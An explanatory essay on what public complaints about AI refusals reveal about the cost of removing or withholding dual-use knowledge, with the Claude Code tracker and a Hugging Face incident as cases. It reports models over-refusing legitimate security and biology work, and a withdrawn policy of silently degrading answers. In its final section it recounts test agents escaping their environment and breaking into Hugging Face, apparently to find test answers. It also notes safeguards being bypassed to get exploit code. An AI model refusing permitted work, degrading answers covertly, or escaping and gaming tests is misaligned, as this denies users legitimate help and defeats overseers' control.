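# Public complaints about AI refusals as evidence of what removing dual-use knowledge costs

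## How knowledge is removed or withheld, and what a user sees

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both legitimate work and serious harm, such as how a pathogen spreads or how an attacker exploits a software flaw. Large language models learn a good deal of it from their training text, and their developers have two broad ways of keeping it from people who would misuse it. Knowledge removal keeps the material out of the model or takes it out afterwards. Withholding leaves it in but stops the model from sharing it. Both methods also deny answers to some people with legitimate reasons to ask, and security researchers, physicians and scientists often complain about this publicly. Some readers treat these complaints as a sign of what legitimate users would lose if the knowledge were removed.

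After Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and professor at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained on X, "The word 'cancer' is flagged as a biosecurity risk by Claude Fable 5!" *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quoted his post alongside bug reports from programmers, one of whom could not get help with a résumé for a security job.

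Even if every word of the post is accurate, it provides very little direct evidence about the effects of removing knowledge, because Fable 5 had plenty of knowledge about biology. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with a deliberate block on almost all biology queries, and that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

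On a more generous reading, a scientist whose questions go to a weaker model sees roughly what would happen if the strong model had never learned the subject. That seems partly right, but the scientist's experience could overstate or understate the loss from removal. It could overstate the loss because the launch block covered nearly a whole field, while removal might take out only a narrow part of it. It could understate the loss because a developer can lift a block for a vetted immunologist, and users can usually tell when they have been blocked. A gap in the model's knowledge can't be lifted for one user and comes with no notice. The complaint therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss from removal, and it isn't evidence about that loss at all until someone works out why the user didn't get the answer.

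### Where an answer can get lost

The earliest way to keep knowledge out of a language model is to filter its pretraining data. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and the developer can remove text from that corpus beforehand so that the model never learns what was in it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that bears on weapons. A keyword list cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main corpus, and a small classifier could then check the rest. For their most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged, choosing to err on the side of removing too much. In the final stage of training, which used more specialized text, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore rated close to half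 of what the list alone removed as harmless science.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) marked individual tokens for filtering instead of whole documents, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous subjects. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

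After filtering, the model lacks the knowledge, apart from whatever slipped past the filter. No setting restores it for an approved user, so the developer has to train the model further, keep a second, unfiltered model for vetted customers, or supply the facts from outside. Users aren't told that the knowledge is missing. They may get a confabulation (a fluent, confident answer that is false) or a refusal (an explicit statement that the system will not help). Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learn to refuse questions on the missing subject better than an unfiltered one does. A complaint about a refusal therefore does not by itself prove that the model has the relevant knowledge.

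Unlearning comes later and changes a trained model so that it loses, or appears to lose, knowledge it had acquired. One method that O'Brien and colleagues tested, circuit breaking, trains small add-on weights to keep the model's internal activity on harmless text the same while turning its activity on hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one. Often the knowledge only appears to be lost. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a little further training brought it back, so it must have survived in some disconnected form. The developer could give approved users access to the knowledge again by serving them the original version. Everyone else would probably see muddled or wrong text, with no notice explaining why.

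Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, commonly by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer, but doesn't remove the knowledge. The user sees a refusal written by the model. Because this behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, a developer can't switch it off for one customer as easily as it could switch off a separate program. Anthropic runs an access scheme for security professionals, the *Cyber Verification Program*, and warns approved users on its help page that the model may still refuse, and classifiers may still block, some work that their access allows.

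That separate program is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic trains its biology classifier from a written set of rules and deliberately has it block some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin around the dangerous material. In August 2026 the company narrowed that margin, which in its own testing cut biology fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. Here, a false positive means a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks although the developer's own policy allows it. A student's question about cell division is a false positive if the classifier blocks it, but a virologist's research question is not, because Anthropic intends to block that question for now. The virologist may have the stronger complaint, but it is about the policy, so a more accurate classifier would not resolve it.

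Some systems handle a blocked request by fallback, passing it to a less capable model with or without telling the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*, the user sees a notice and an answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, currently Claude Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive security. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Programmers using the API get a stop reason in the response unless they have set up a fallback. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, so a user who misses the notice may judge Fable's knowledge of biology by answers from a model that is less capable in biology.

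Silent degradation occurs when a model's answers get worse, deliberately or by accident, and the developer does not tell the user. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, provided for silently degrading answers to requests about building frontier AI. Anthropic soon changed the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology and its promise to make the safeguard visible. In a case like this, the knowledge remains in the model and the developer can restore full answers at will, but the user sees a poor answer that looks ordinary and would be hard to distinguish from a confabulation.

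| Mechanism | What happens | Still in the model? | Can approved users get it back? | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Developer strikes text from the training data | No, apart from leaks | Only through more training, another model, or facts from outside | No sign of a gap; perhaps a false answer, perhaps a refusal |
| Unlearning | Developer alters the trained model to disrupt the knowledge | Often, in suppressed form | Yes, if the developer serves the original version | No notice; vague, garbled or wrong text |
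| Refusal training | Model learns to decline | Yes | In part | A refusal |
| Safety classifier | A second system stops the request or the answer | Yes | Yes, through looser settings | A block notice, a paused chat or a stop reason |
| Fallback | A weaker model answers instead | Yes in the first model, perhaps not in the second | Yes | On Fable 5, a notice and a label; elsewhere perhaps nothing |
| Silent degradation | Answers get worse without notice | Usually | Yes, if the developer chooses | An ordinary-looking answer |

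At least at Anthropic, professionals can now apply to regain some access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, and offers verified professionals three tiers with progressively fewer blocks. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, with a government ID, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Red Team Access is only for organizations and takes two weeks or more. Biologists can apply to a parallel Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that model's advanced capabilities are available through the two programs. For people who qualify, much of the burden of withholding is therefore paperwork, delay and the remaining blocks, while people who don't qualify still face the full restrictions.

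### From a complaint to a cost

A public complaint has to pass four steps before it says anything about what removal costs.

1. The event happened as the person told it.
2. It is typical of some population: of immunologists, say, or of requests that mention a disease.
3. Missing knowledge caused it.
4. The loss had a size that somebody can state, in hours, money or wrong results.

Anthropic later confirmed a near-total block on biology, which gives reasonable support to Unutmaz's report that he was blocked. But he also claimed that one word triggered the block, which he had to infer because users can't see the trigger. Anthropic says its checks read everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

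The post does not help with the second step. Many biologists were probably blocked in the same way, but the evidence for that is the company's own description of its classifier. More posts would not help without the reporting rate, which is the share of affected people who complain in public. The complaint fails at the third step because the knowledge was in the model. The fourth step requires a comparison that complaints seldom contain. If Opus answered the question, the loss was the difference between its answer and the one Fable would have given, which might be large for a research problem and close to nothing for a question about what a lab result means.

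Most complaints about AI refusals will probably fail at the third step, which is also where outsiders can check the most.

### Tests for withheld and missing knowledge

The cleanest test runs the same model twice, once as the public gets it and once with its safeguards lifted for approved users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports such a comparison for Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark sets ten challenges in planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations, and the company gave the model five attempts at each challenge under each level of access. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest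 AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the success rate with no safeguards at all was 67.6%, which is practically the same. (Fifty pass-or-fail trials can't produce 67.6%, so that figure must rest on some other count.)

The model was the same each time, so missing knowledge can't explain the public version's score of zero. Even under Red Team Access, the model failed 16 times, so a user blocked by the safeguards on a similar task loses roughly a two-in-three chance of success rather than a certain success.

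On ordinary work the gap is much smaller. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%, and part of that difference may be noise. Opus models also finished most of the tasks on which Fable's safeguards were triggered, so the gap measures the effect of withholding knowledge when another model is available to take over.

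This test can prove that a model has the knowledge, if it succeeds with the safeguards off, but it can't prove that anyone removed it. A model that still fails may never have been good enough, or the approved tier may still contain blocks and trained refusals. The test also can't detect removal by filtering the pretraining data, because both versions would lack the knowledge, and Rathi and Radford note that most frontier developers do some basic filtering for safety. So far, the developer has run all the published comparisons itself.

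Anyone can run the second test, which is to give the same task to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. This avoids having a company's classifier between the user and the model. If the open model succeeds, a language model can do the task and the necessary knowledge was available to learn from. The closed model may still lack that knowledge, because a different developer trained it on different data. A failure is even harder to interpret, because the open model may be weaker.

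Comparing matched models avoids much of this problem. O'Brien and colleagues released models of identical design, trained on the same quantity of text, with and without the filter, so a difference between them points to the filter. But the models have only 6.9 billion parameters, and training stopped once the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a four-option test of weapons-related biology. Neither is likely to solve an immunologist's research problem, and if both fail, the tester learns nothing about the filter's effect.

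The third test puts the missing facts into the prompt. If a model gives a wrong answer about how two drugs interact, for example, the tester pastes in the relevant paragraph from a pharmacology reference and asks again. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use information supplied this way even though they lack it internally, so a sharp improvement suggests that the model lacked the fact but could reason with it. However, almost any model does better with the reference text in its prompt, including one that had the fact and failed to recall it. The test also measures reading comprehension rather than reasoning if the paragraph more or less contains the answer.

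A tester can also make the opposite mistake. Circuit breaking can suppress a subject even when the facts are in the prompt, which might lead the tester to conclude that the model is just bad at pharmacology. If a classifier is blocking the answer, adding the facts to the prompt either changes nothing or adds more text that could trigger the classifier.

Repeated sampling takes less effort than any of these and needs no second model. The tester asks the same factual question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and checks whether the answers agree. If the model has learned a dosage, it should give the same one repeatedly, but if it is making one up, its answers will tend to vary.

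But a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. It will repeat a popular error from its training text, and if the service runs with little randomness, it may also repeat its own invention. Consistent refusals don't show whether the model knows the answer. Differing answers can mislead too, because a service may fall back to another model on some attempts, leaving the tester comparing two models without realizing it. The tester therefore has to note which model answered each time, where the service shows it, and check the answers against a source outside the model. That check is hard for the people who complain, because a user who already had a reliable source would often have had no need to ask.

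## What complaint counts on the Claude Code issue tracker show

A dated list of complaints might show whether wrongful refusals are becoming more common, which one immunologist's post can't. Users of Claude Code create such a list when they report problems on its public issue tracker at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, and it lets a Claude model read files, write code and run commands on the user's computer.

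Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The Register then reported that issues about wrongful usage-policy refusals had risen from a few a month to more than 30 in April. Claude reportedly compiled the graph behind that figure, so the count depends on a language model's classification of the issues. Secondhand accounts disagree about the earlier months, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

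SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of The Register's article, mentions complaints involving ordinary conversations about software, tasks in computational structural biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity. Some users said that Claude wouldn't process prompts in Russian. Others found that their approved exemption for security work had no effect when they used the API. In his blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) says he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and got an error message about restricted cyber content.

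A week before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it would limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with strong hacking skills, and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. It called Opus 4.7 the first such model and said the safeguards would detect and block requests that pointed to prohibited or high-risk cyber uses. Anthropic hoped to learn enough from this to release Mythos-class models broadly. The complaints therefore resulted partly from a trial meant to find out how the safeguards behaved with real users.

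Opus 4.7 was available for only the second half of April, so some of that month's complaints may be about the earlier model. On April 6, PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology site, reported that Claude Code had begun to block exploit development and vulnerability analysis that had worked days earlier, citing a GitHub issue from April 5. A daily graph of complaints, with the model named for each issue, would show whether the rise began with Opus 4.7 or with the safeguards that preceded it.

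The total also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a blog post by rentierdigital, describes hundreds of issues and blames many of April's refusals on an instruction that Claude Code adds whenever it reads a file. According to the post, the model treats this instruction as an order not to improve the code and stops work. This is one blogger's unverified diagnosis, but if it is right, accurate counts of "refusals" and "usage-policy refusals" could differ by a factor of ten.

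### What goes into the count

A month's complaints are the product of three quantities:

Complaints = users exposed × share wrongly blocked × reporting rate

The users exposed are the people who used the tool that month. The share wrongly blocked is the fraction of them who were wrongly blocked at least once, and the reporting rate is the fraction of those blocked users who filed a public issue about it. Only the share wrongly blocked describes how the safeguards behave, but the tracker shows only the product of all three terms.

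Suppose a tool has 100,000 users in one month, its safeguards wrongly block 1% of them, and 0.5% of those 1,000 people complain. That produces five complaints. Some months later, the tool has 150,000 monthly users, and publicity has doubled the reporting rate to 1%. If 30 complaints arrive that month, 3,000 people were wrongly blocked, or 2% of users. Complaints have risen sixfold, but the share of users wrongly blocked has only doubled. The rest of the increase comes from having 1.5 times as many users and twice the reporting rate.

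These numbers are all invented, and others would fit the complaint counts equally well. If publicity had quadrupled the reporting rate, the share wrongly blocked would not have risen. If the reporting rate had instead halved because frustrated users stopped reporting, that share would have risen eightfold.

The number of Claude Code users and the share of them asking about exploits may both have risen in April. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson on "extraordinary demand" over the preceding months, but it is unclear from this how many of the new customers used Claude Code. News of a model with unusual hacking skills probably led more security researchers to try Claude, and an unchanged classifier would block a larger share of users if a larger share asked about exploits.

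The small counts add to the uncertainty. If complaints rose from 5 in one month to 30 in another, and people filed them independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true increase would run from about twofold to about twentyfold. People who read one another's complaints don't act independently, so the real interval is wider.

The tracker gained roughly 1,800 entries in one week of May, including proposed code changes, which GitHub numbers in the same sequence as issues. This estimate comes from a user called yurukusa, whose tally of recurring Claude Code problems dates issue number 60,366 to May 18 and number 62,205 to May 25. If April was similar, 30 usage-policy complaints made up less than half of one percent of the month's entries. Yurukusa also counted 195 issues in two weeks about one group of faults in Anthropic's desktop product. Either wrongful blocks were rare among Claude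 Code users, or most of the people who encountered one didn't file an issue.

### Who complains and who doesn't

Dissatisfied customers often find it easier to leave than to complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can stop buying it (exit) or protest (voice). He argued that easy exit can weaken voice, and that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave, which deprives the company of its most useful critics.

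Users of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, can switch to another model from a menu in seconds. In a thread on its forum, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, one user wrote that "don't use 4.7" was the only remedy that had worked and that Opus 4.6 was as good as ever. Users who switched without posting left no public trace. Switching is more trouble for people who have built their work around Claude Code, so by Hirschman's argument we would expect more complaints per wrongful block from them. We would also expect complaints to fall eventually if the safeguards stay too strict, because the people most affected will have left.

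Other people never make the request. A contributor to *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy* advised taking care with prompts about routine security matters such as passwords, and avoiding the phrase "reverse engineer". Another described working out in advance what the model might touch while solving a problem. People who learn to do this meet fewer blocks and file fewer complaints, but they have lost time and perhaps given up on some tasks. The formula doesn't count this loss, because a request that nobody sends can't be wrongly blocked.

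A prominent complainant, by contrast, raises the count. According to PiunikaWeb, Tim Becker posted on X that he got the same error on each of several exploit-development sessions he tried to resume, and others in the security community soon reported it too. Theo, a developer with a large online following, posted that Claude Code failed when he asked it to analyze its own source code. People who read such posts learn that an error they took for their own mistake is a known problem, and that complaining might get a response. Some of them then report real blocks they would otherwise not have mentioned, which makes the count more complete but useless for comparison with an earlier month in which nobody prominent had complained.

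Press coverage can also increase the number of complaints. Two days before Opus 4.7 came out, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on complaints about Claude's performance. Those complaints had other causes, which Anthropic later traced to changes in its products, but a customer who has just read about them may be quicker to report a refusal. The Register's graph could also have brought in more issues, though only after its publication.

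Duplicates inflate a count more directly. One Cursor user reported that Opus 4.7 had refused to change a setting from true to false. The report has its own thread, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), and appears again in the longer thread with the same request ID, which identifies a single request. The report in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* also appears in the longer thread. A count of posts across the forum would include each report twice. On the Claude Code tracker, according to yurukusa, a bot had sorted usage-policy reports into three chains of duplicates by mid-May. But issues marked as duplicates may come from different people who each lost time, in which case they should count separately when measuring harm, even if they count as one fault.

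Some of the refusals people complain about may have been correct. Nobody checks whether a person who describes a task as defensive security is telling the truth, and a criminal whose request Claude refuses has good reason to call it innocent. Honest people can also misjudge their own case. One Cursor user said Opus 4.7 had been right to block him, because his instructions read as though he wanted to add a negative bias to a system. He had meant the opposite, and said the blocks stopped when he explained this with an example. He may be wrong about why they stopped, since any added text changes what the filter reads.

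Many honest complaints are also about the policy rather than false positives. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use," such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive tools. It says the safeguards block the second category by default even though it has legitimate defensive applications. Becker's exploit development seems to fall within that category. The user who was working on a project to schedule assembly-line work, and whose final prompt before giving up was "hello!", is much more likely to have hit a false positive. A count that combines both kinds of complaint can't show how accurate the classifier is or how much legitimate work the policy prevents.

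The tracker probably also favors odd complaints over ordinary ones, because a model's refusal to say hello makes a better story than its refusal to answer a borderline question about network scanning. Satisfied users have no reason to open a GitHub issue, so the tracker is unlikely to reflect views like that of the blogger Zvi, who wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that the new model was a substantial improvement overall.

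### What other fields have measured

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades because they rely on spontaneous reports, in which doctors and patients choose whether to report a suspected side effect. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared such reports with a fuller count from another source. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 82% and 98%.

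If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. At 82% it represents between five and six, and at 98% it represents 50, so the multiplier varies ninefold across the middle half of the estimates. These estimates come from medicine, where official schemes collect reports and many of the reporters are professionals. GitHub complaints have no comparable scheme, and their reporting rate could easily be far below 6%. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply April's 30 issues by 17 and conclude that about 500 users were wrongly blocked.

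Severity also affects how often people report problems. In several of the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, doctors failed to report a median of 95% of all reactions and 80% of serious ones, so they were about four times as likely to report a serious reaction as a typical one. If programmers behave similarly, a change that makes wrongful blocks rarer but more disruptive could increase complaints.

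Research on online reviews has found a related pattern called extremity bias, in which people with strong opinions are more likely to post than people with moderate ones. *The Polarity of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Ratings commonly clustered at the top of the scale, with a smaller group at the bottom and few in between. The paper attributes much of this to who chose to write reviews. An issue tracker would show only the equivalent of the low ratings.

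The direction of the bias varies by platform. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, found that eBay traders were more likely to leave feedback when they were satisfied. Traders rated each other, and a bad rating could prompt one in return. A Claude Code user who complains risks no such retaliation, so applying the eBay correction unchanged would push the estimate the wrong way.

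### Which corrections carry over

Researchers can apply Hazell and Shakir's method to the issue tracker, though not their figures. They need a second source of data that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to complain. Anthropic could draw a random sample of blocked requests and have reviewers judge each one against the written policy, which would show the share of blocks that were wrong. With records of how many people each month's blocks affected, the company could also estimate the reporting rate by comparing the number of wrongly blocked users with the number of issues. The reviewers would still have trouble judging intent, since a defender and an attacker can send the same words. Outsiders can't do this without the company's help because the requests are private.

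Surveys could reach people who don't complain. In an experiment reported in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018), some participants chose whether to review their employer and others had to. The two groups produced different distributions of ratings, and fairly high payments reduced the difference. Anthropic or Cursor could likewise pay a random selection of users to report whether the safeguards had stopped legitimate work that month. Questions about tasks they had avoided would cover requests that never reached a classifier. The company would also have to survey people who had recently canceled. Usage logs could help track departures by showing how many people switched models or stopped sending requests just after a block, compared with similar users who weren't blocked.

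Another method from drug safety needs only public data. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) described the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the same share for other drugs. Total reports serve as a rough substitute for the unknown number of patients. For the tracker, the method would compare usage-policy complaints as a share of all issues before and after Opus 4.7. Suppose there were five such complaints among 2,000 issues in an earlier month and 30 among 8,000 in April. The number of complaints would have risen sixfold, but their share of all issues would have risen by only half, from 0.25% to 0.375%.

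The 2,000 and 8,000 are invented, but anyone could collect the real totals from GitHub. The correction accounts for growth in the number of users and any general increase in willingness to file issues, but not for publicity about refusals in particular. If an unrelated fault brings in thousands of issues, as may have happened in April, the share of refusal complaints can also fall even though the safeguards are blocking more people.

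Duplicate reports can reveal a reporting rate without a second source of data, at least for city services. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2023) applied this idea to more than 100,000 reports from New York and more than 900,000 from Chicago in *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*. A city doesn't know how long a fallen tree lay across a street before the first call, or how many other fallen trees nobody called about. But it knows the tree is there from the first call until its removal, so any further calls in that time show how quickly residents report it.

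In the simplest version, calls about a fallen tree arrive at a constant average rate of λ per day. To estimate λ, the city divides the number of duplicate calls about many similar trees by the total number of days those trees stayed in place after the first call. With 25 duplicates over 100 days, λ is 0.25 a day, and the average delay before the first call is 1/λ, or four days. If wind or a neighbor removes a tree after five days, the chance that nobody has reported it by then is e^(−0.25 × 5), or about 29%. The researchers found that reporting speeds differed substantially between neighborhoods, so the city would have misjudged where the problems were if it had relied on raw call counts.

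Most wrongful blocks happen in one person's private session, so nobody else can report them as they could a fallen tree. The method could work for a fault that many people run into, such as a public code project whose text triggers the classifier for everyone who opens it. Claude Code's failure on its own source code may have been one of these. An analyst would need to know when the fault ended and when every duplicate report was filed, including those a bot closed. They would also need to know how many people ran into the fault, since λ is a rate for the whole population and doesn't by itself give one person's chance of reporting.

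Even then, the method assumes that one report doesn't affect the next. Someone who finds an existing GitHub issue may add a thumbs-up instead of filing another, which makes the reporting rate look too low. A popular post about the fault would make it look too high. Some of this happens with reports to cities too, but reading other people's reports is a normal part of filing one on GitHub.

### A classifier and a training change in the same release

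Opus 4.7 also brought a change more directly relevant to what users lose when knowledge is removed. Anthropic confirmed in the launch announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without affecting its other abilities. The announcement mentions this only in a parenthesis and doesn't describe the method or how well it worked. If the effort worked, the model may have lacked some knowledge or skill it would otherwise have had, and users would have encountered that loss on the same day as the stricter classifier.

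The usage-policy complaints are almost certainly about the classifier. They quote a fixed error message that refers to Anthropic's policy, and some of the blocked prompts required no cyber skill. In the Cursor thread, one user was repeatedly blocked when sending "Go ahead" to approve a plan that Opus 4.7 had just proposed. Reduced hacking skills would not prevent a model from carrying out its own plan for ordinary software.

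Complaints about the older model support this. PiunikaWeb's report predates Opus 4.7. In *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, a Cursor user running Opus 4.6 in May got the same policy error every few minutes, with the tag "cyber_policy_review" in the technical details. Anthropic had announced no training-time reduction for Opus 4.6, so a classifier can produce these complaints without one.

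The training change would produce no error message, so a complaint about it would look quite different. A security engineer might notice that Opus 4.7 had overlooked a flaw that Opus 4.6 used to find, or had written an exploit that didn't run. The engineer would probably report this as a drop in quality, so it would not appear in The Register's count of usage-policy refusals. In April, it would also have been easy to blame the drop on something else. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a separate set of complaints about worse answers to three changes in its products.

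The classifier also blocks many of the requests that would reveal a loss of skill. If it blocks a user's request to develop an exploit, the user never finds out whether the model could have done it. The near absence of public complaints about missing cyber knowledge in Opus 4.7 is therefore weak evidence that the model had kept that knowledge.

Users with approved access were better able to test whether Opus 4.7 had lost capability. According to Anthropic, the Cyber Verification Program covered Opus 4.7 with a single level of access before the three tiers arrived in October. An approved user could have given Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the same security task, checked that no block had interfered, and compared the results. A complaint based on that comparison would be the first in this case that could credibly be about lost capability.

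Testing whether Opus 4.7 performs worse than Opus 4.6 would still take many attempts. On CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Anthropic's launch chart lists Opus 4.6 at 73.8% and Opus 4.7 at 73.1%. At those rates, either model fails more than a quarter of the time, so one failure by the newer model is weak evidence that it is worse. Reliably detecting a difference that small (80% power at the 5% significance level) would take about 62,000 tasks per model. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points, from 83% to 73%, would take about 270 per model.

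Opus 4.6 may also be the wrong comparison. Opus 4.7 was better at programming in general, and cyber skill tends to improve along with it. Anthropic later described Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without specific cyber training, and said that any cyber skill probably came from general gains. On that view, Opus 4.7 should have scored higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, and a flat score could hide a real reduction. It could also mean that the benchmark didn't measure what improved in this version. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to test Opus 4.7 against a version trained the same way but without the reduction, and only Anthropic could make one.

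## Security teams blocked during real work, and the Hugging Face investigation

Security researchers began complaining about Claude Fable 5 soon after its release. In June 2026, TechCrunch reported that one of them, Valentina Palmiotti, couldn't get the model to read a blog post. Another, Matt Suiche, thought certain keywords were triggering the safeguards, though he defended Anthropic for being cautious early on.

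Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain Palmiotti's trouble, because a model that knows little about a subject can still read a post about it. There is also direct evidence that Fable 5 knows a good deal about hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, it shares its underlying model with a less restricted Mythos version, as Fable 5.1 does. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Suiche's idea about keywords is as hard to check as Unutmaz's claim about the word "cancer".

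TechCrunch's July report covered offensive researchers, who look for exploitable flaws in software and often write a working attack to prove a flaw is real. Some of them had passed the AI developers' vetting and still couldn't rely on the models. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the same complaints, the same request might get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days. One full answer suggests that the model had the knowledge all along, unless the service switched models in between.

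Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained that such refusals matter because it is very hard to tell whether a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice, depend on a rare configuration, or not let an attacker do what the developers fear. A team that can't try may rush out a needless fix or delay fixing a dangerous flaw. These are real harms that someone could in principle count. But a working exploit is also what an attacker most wants, and Anthropic's default block deliberately covers exploit development.

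Some teams have moved to open-weight models that they run themselves. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les chercheurs* (2026) blames the safeguards for driving them away, and Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, similarly described law-abiding specialists turning to Chinese models. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said his colleagues use hosted frontier models mostly for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form), but look for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems to keep the material in-house. InternetUA notes that an undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would have good reason to keep that work off other companies' servers even if no model ever refused it.

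Two more complaints from July differ mainly in how easily an outsider could check them. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter, reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused when the writer's team asked for a security review of OpenWorker, the team's own open-source project. The code is public, so anyone with an account could send the same request. The other complaint makes a much stronger claim with much less evidence. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the venture capitalist David Sacks repeated a developer's claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on them. That is one user's account, and without the bugs, the prompts and the refusals, nobody can tell what the American models turned down.

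### The log that Claude would not read

The strongest complaint came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face didn't yet know who was behind the attack when it published its first account on July 16.

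According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the responders had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, extract the technical traces that identify the attacker, map which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

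The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), on its own hardware. The team reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

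Its co-founder Clément Delangue was less restrained, saying in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get their accounts flagged. On X he wrote that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones." Delangue has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models. But that interest gives little reason to doubt that the block happened, because the company reported it alongside an embarrassing breach of its own systems.

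The first disclosure, on July 16, did not name any blocked model. On July 27, Hugging Face published a longer forensic timeline that named Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the timeline's statement that the models "refused a large part of that work," which implies that they did some of it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* leaves out this qualification and says only that the safeguards blocked the requests. The first disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, but the accounts of the later timeline mention only Anthropic's models, so it is unclear whether an OpenAI model also refused.

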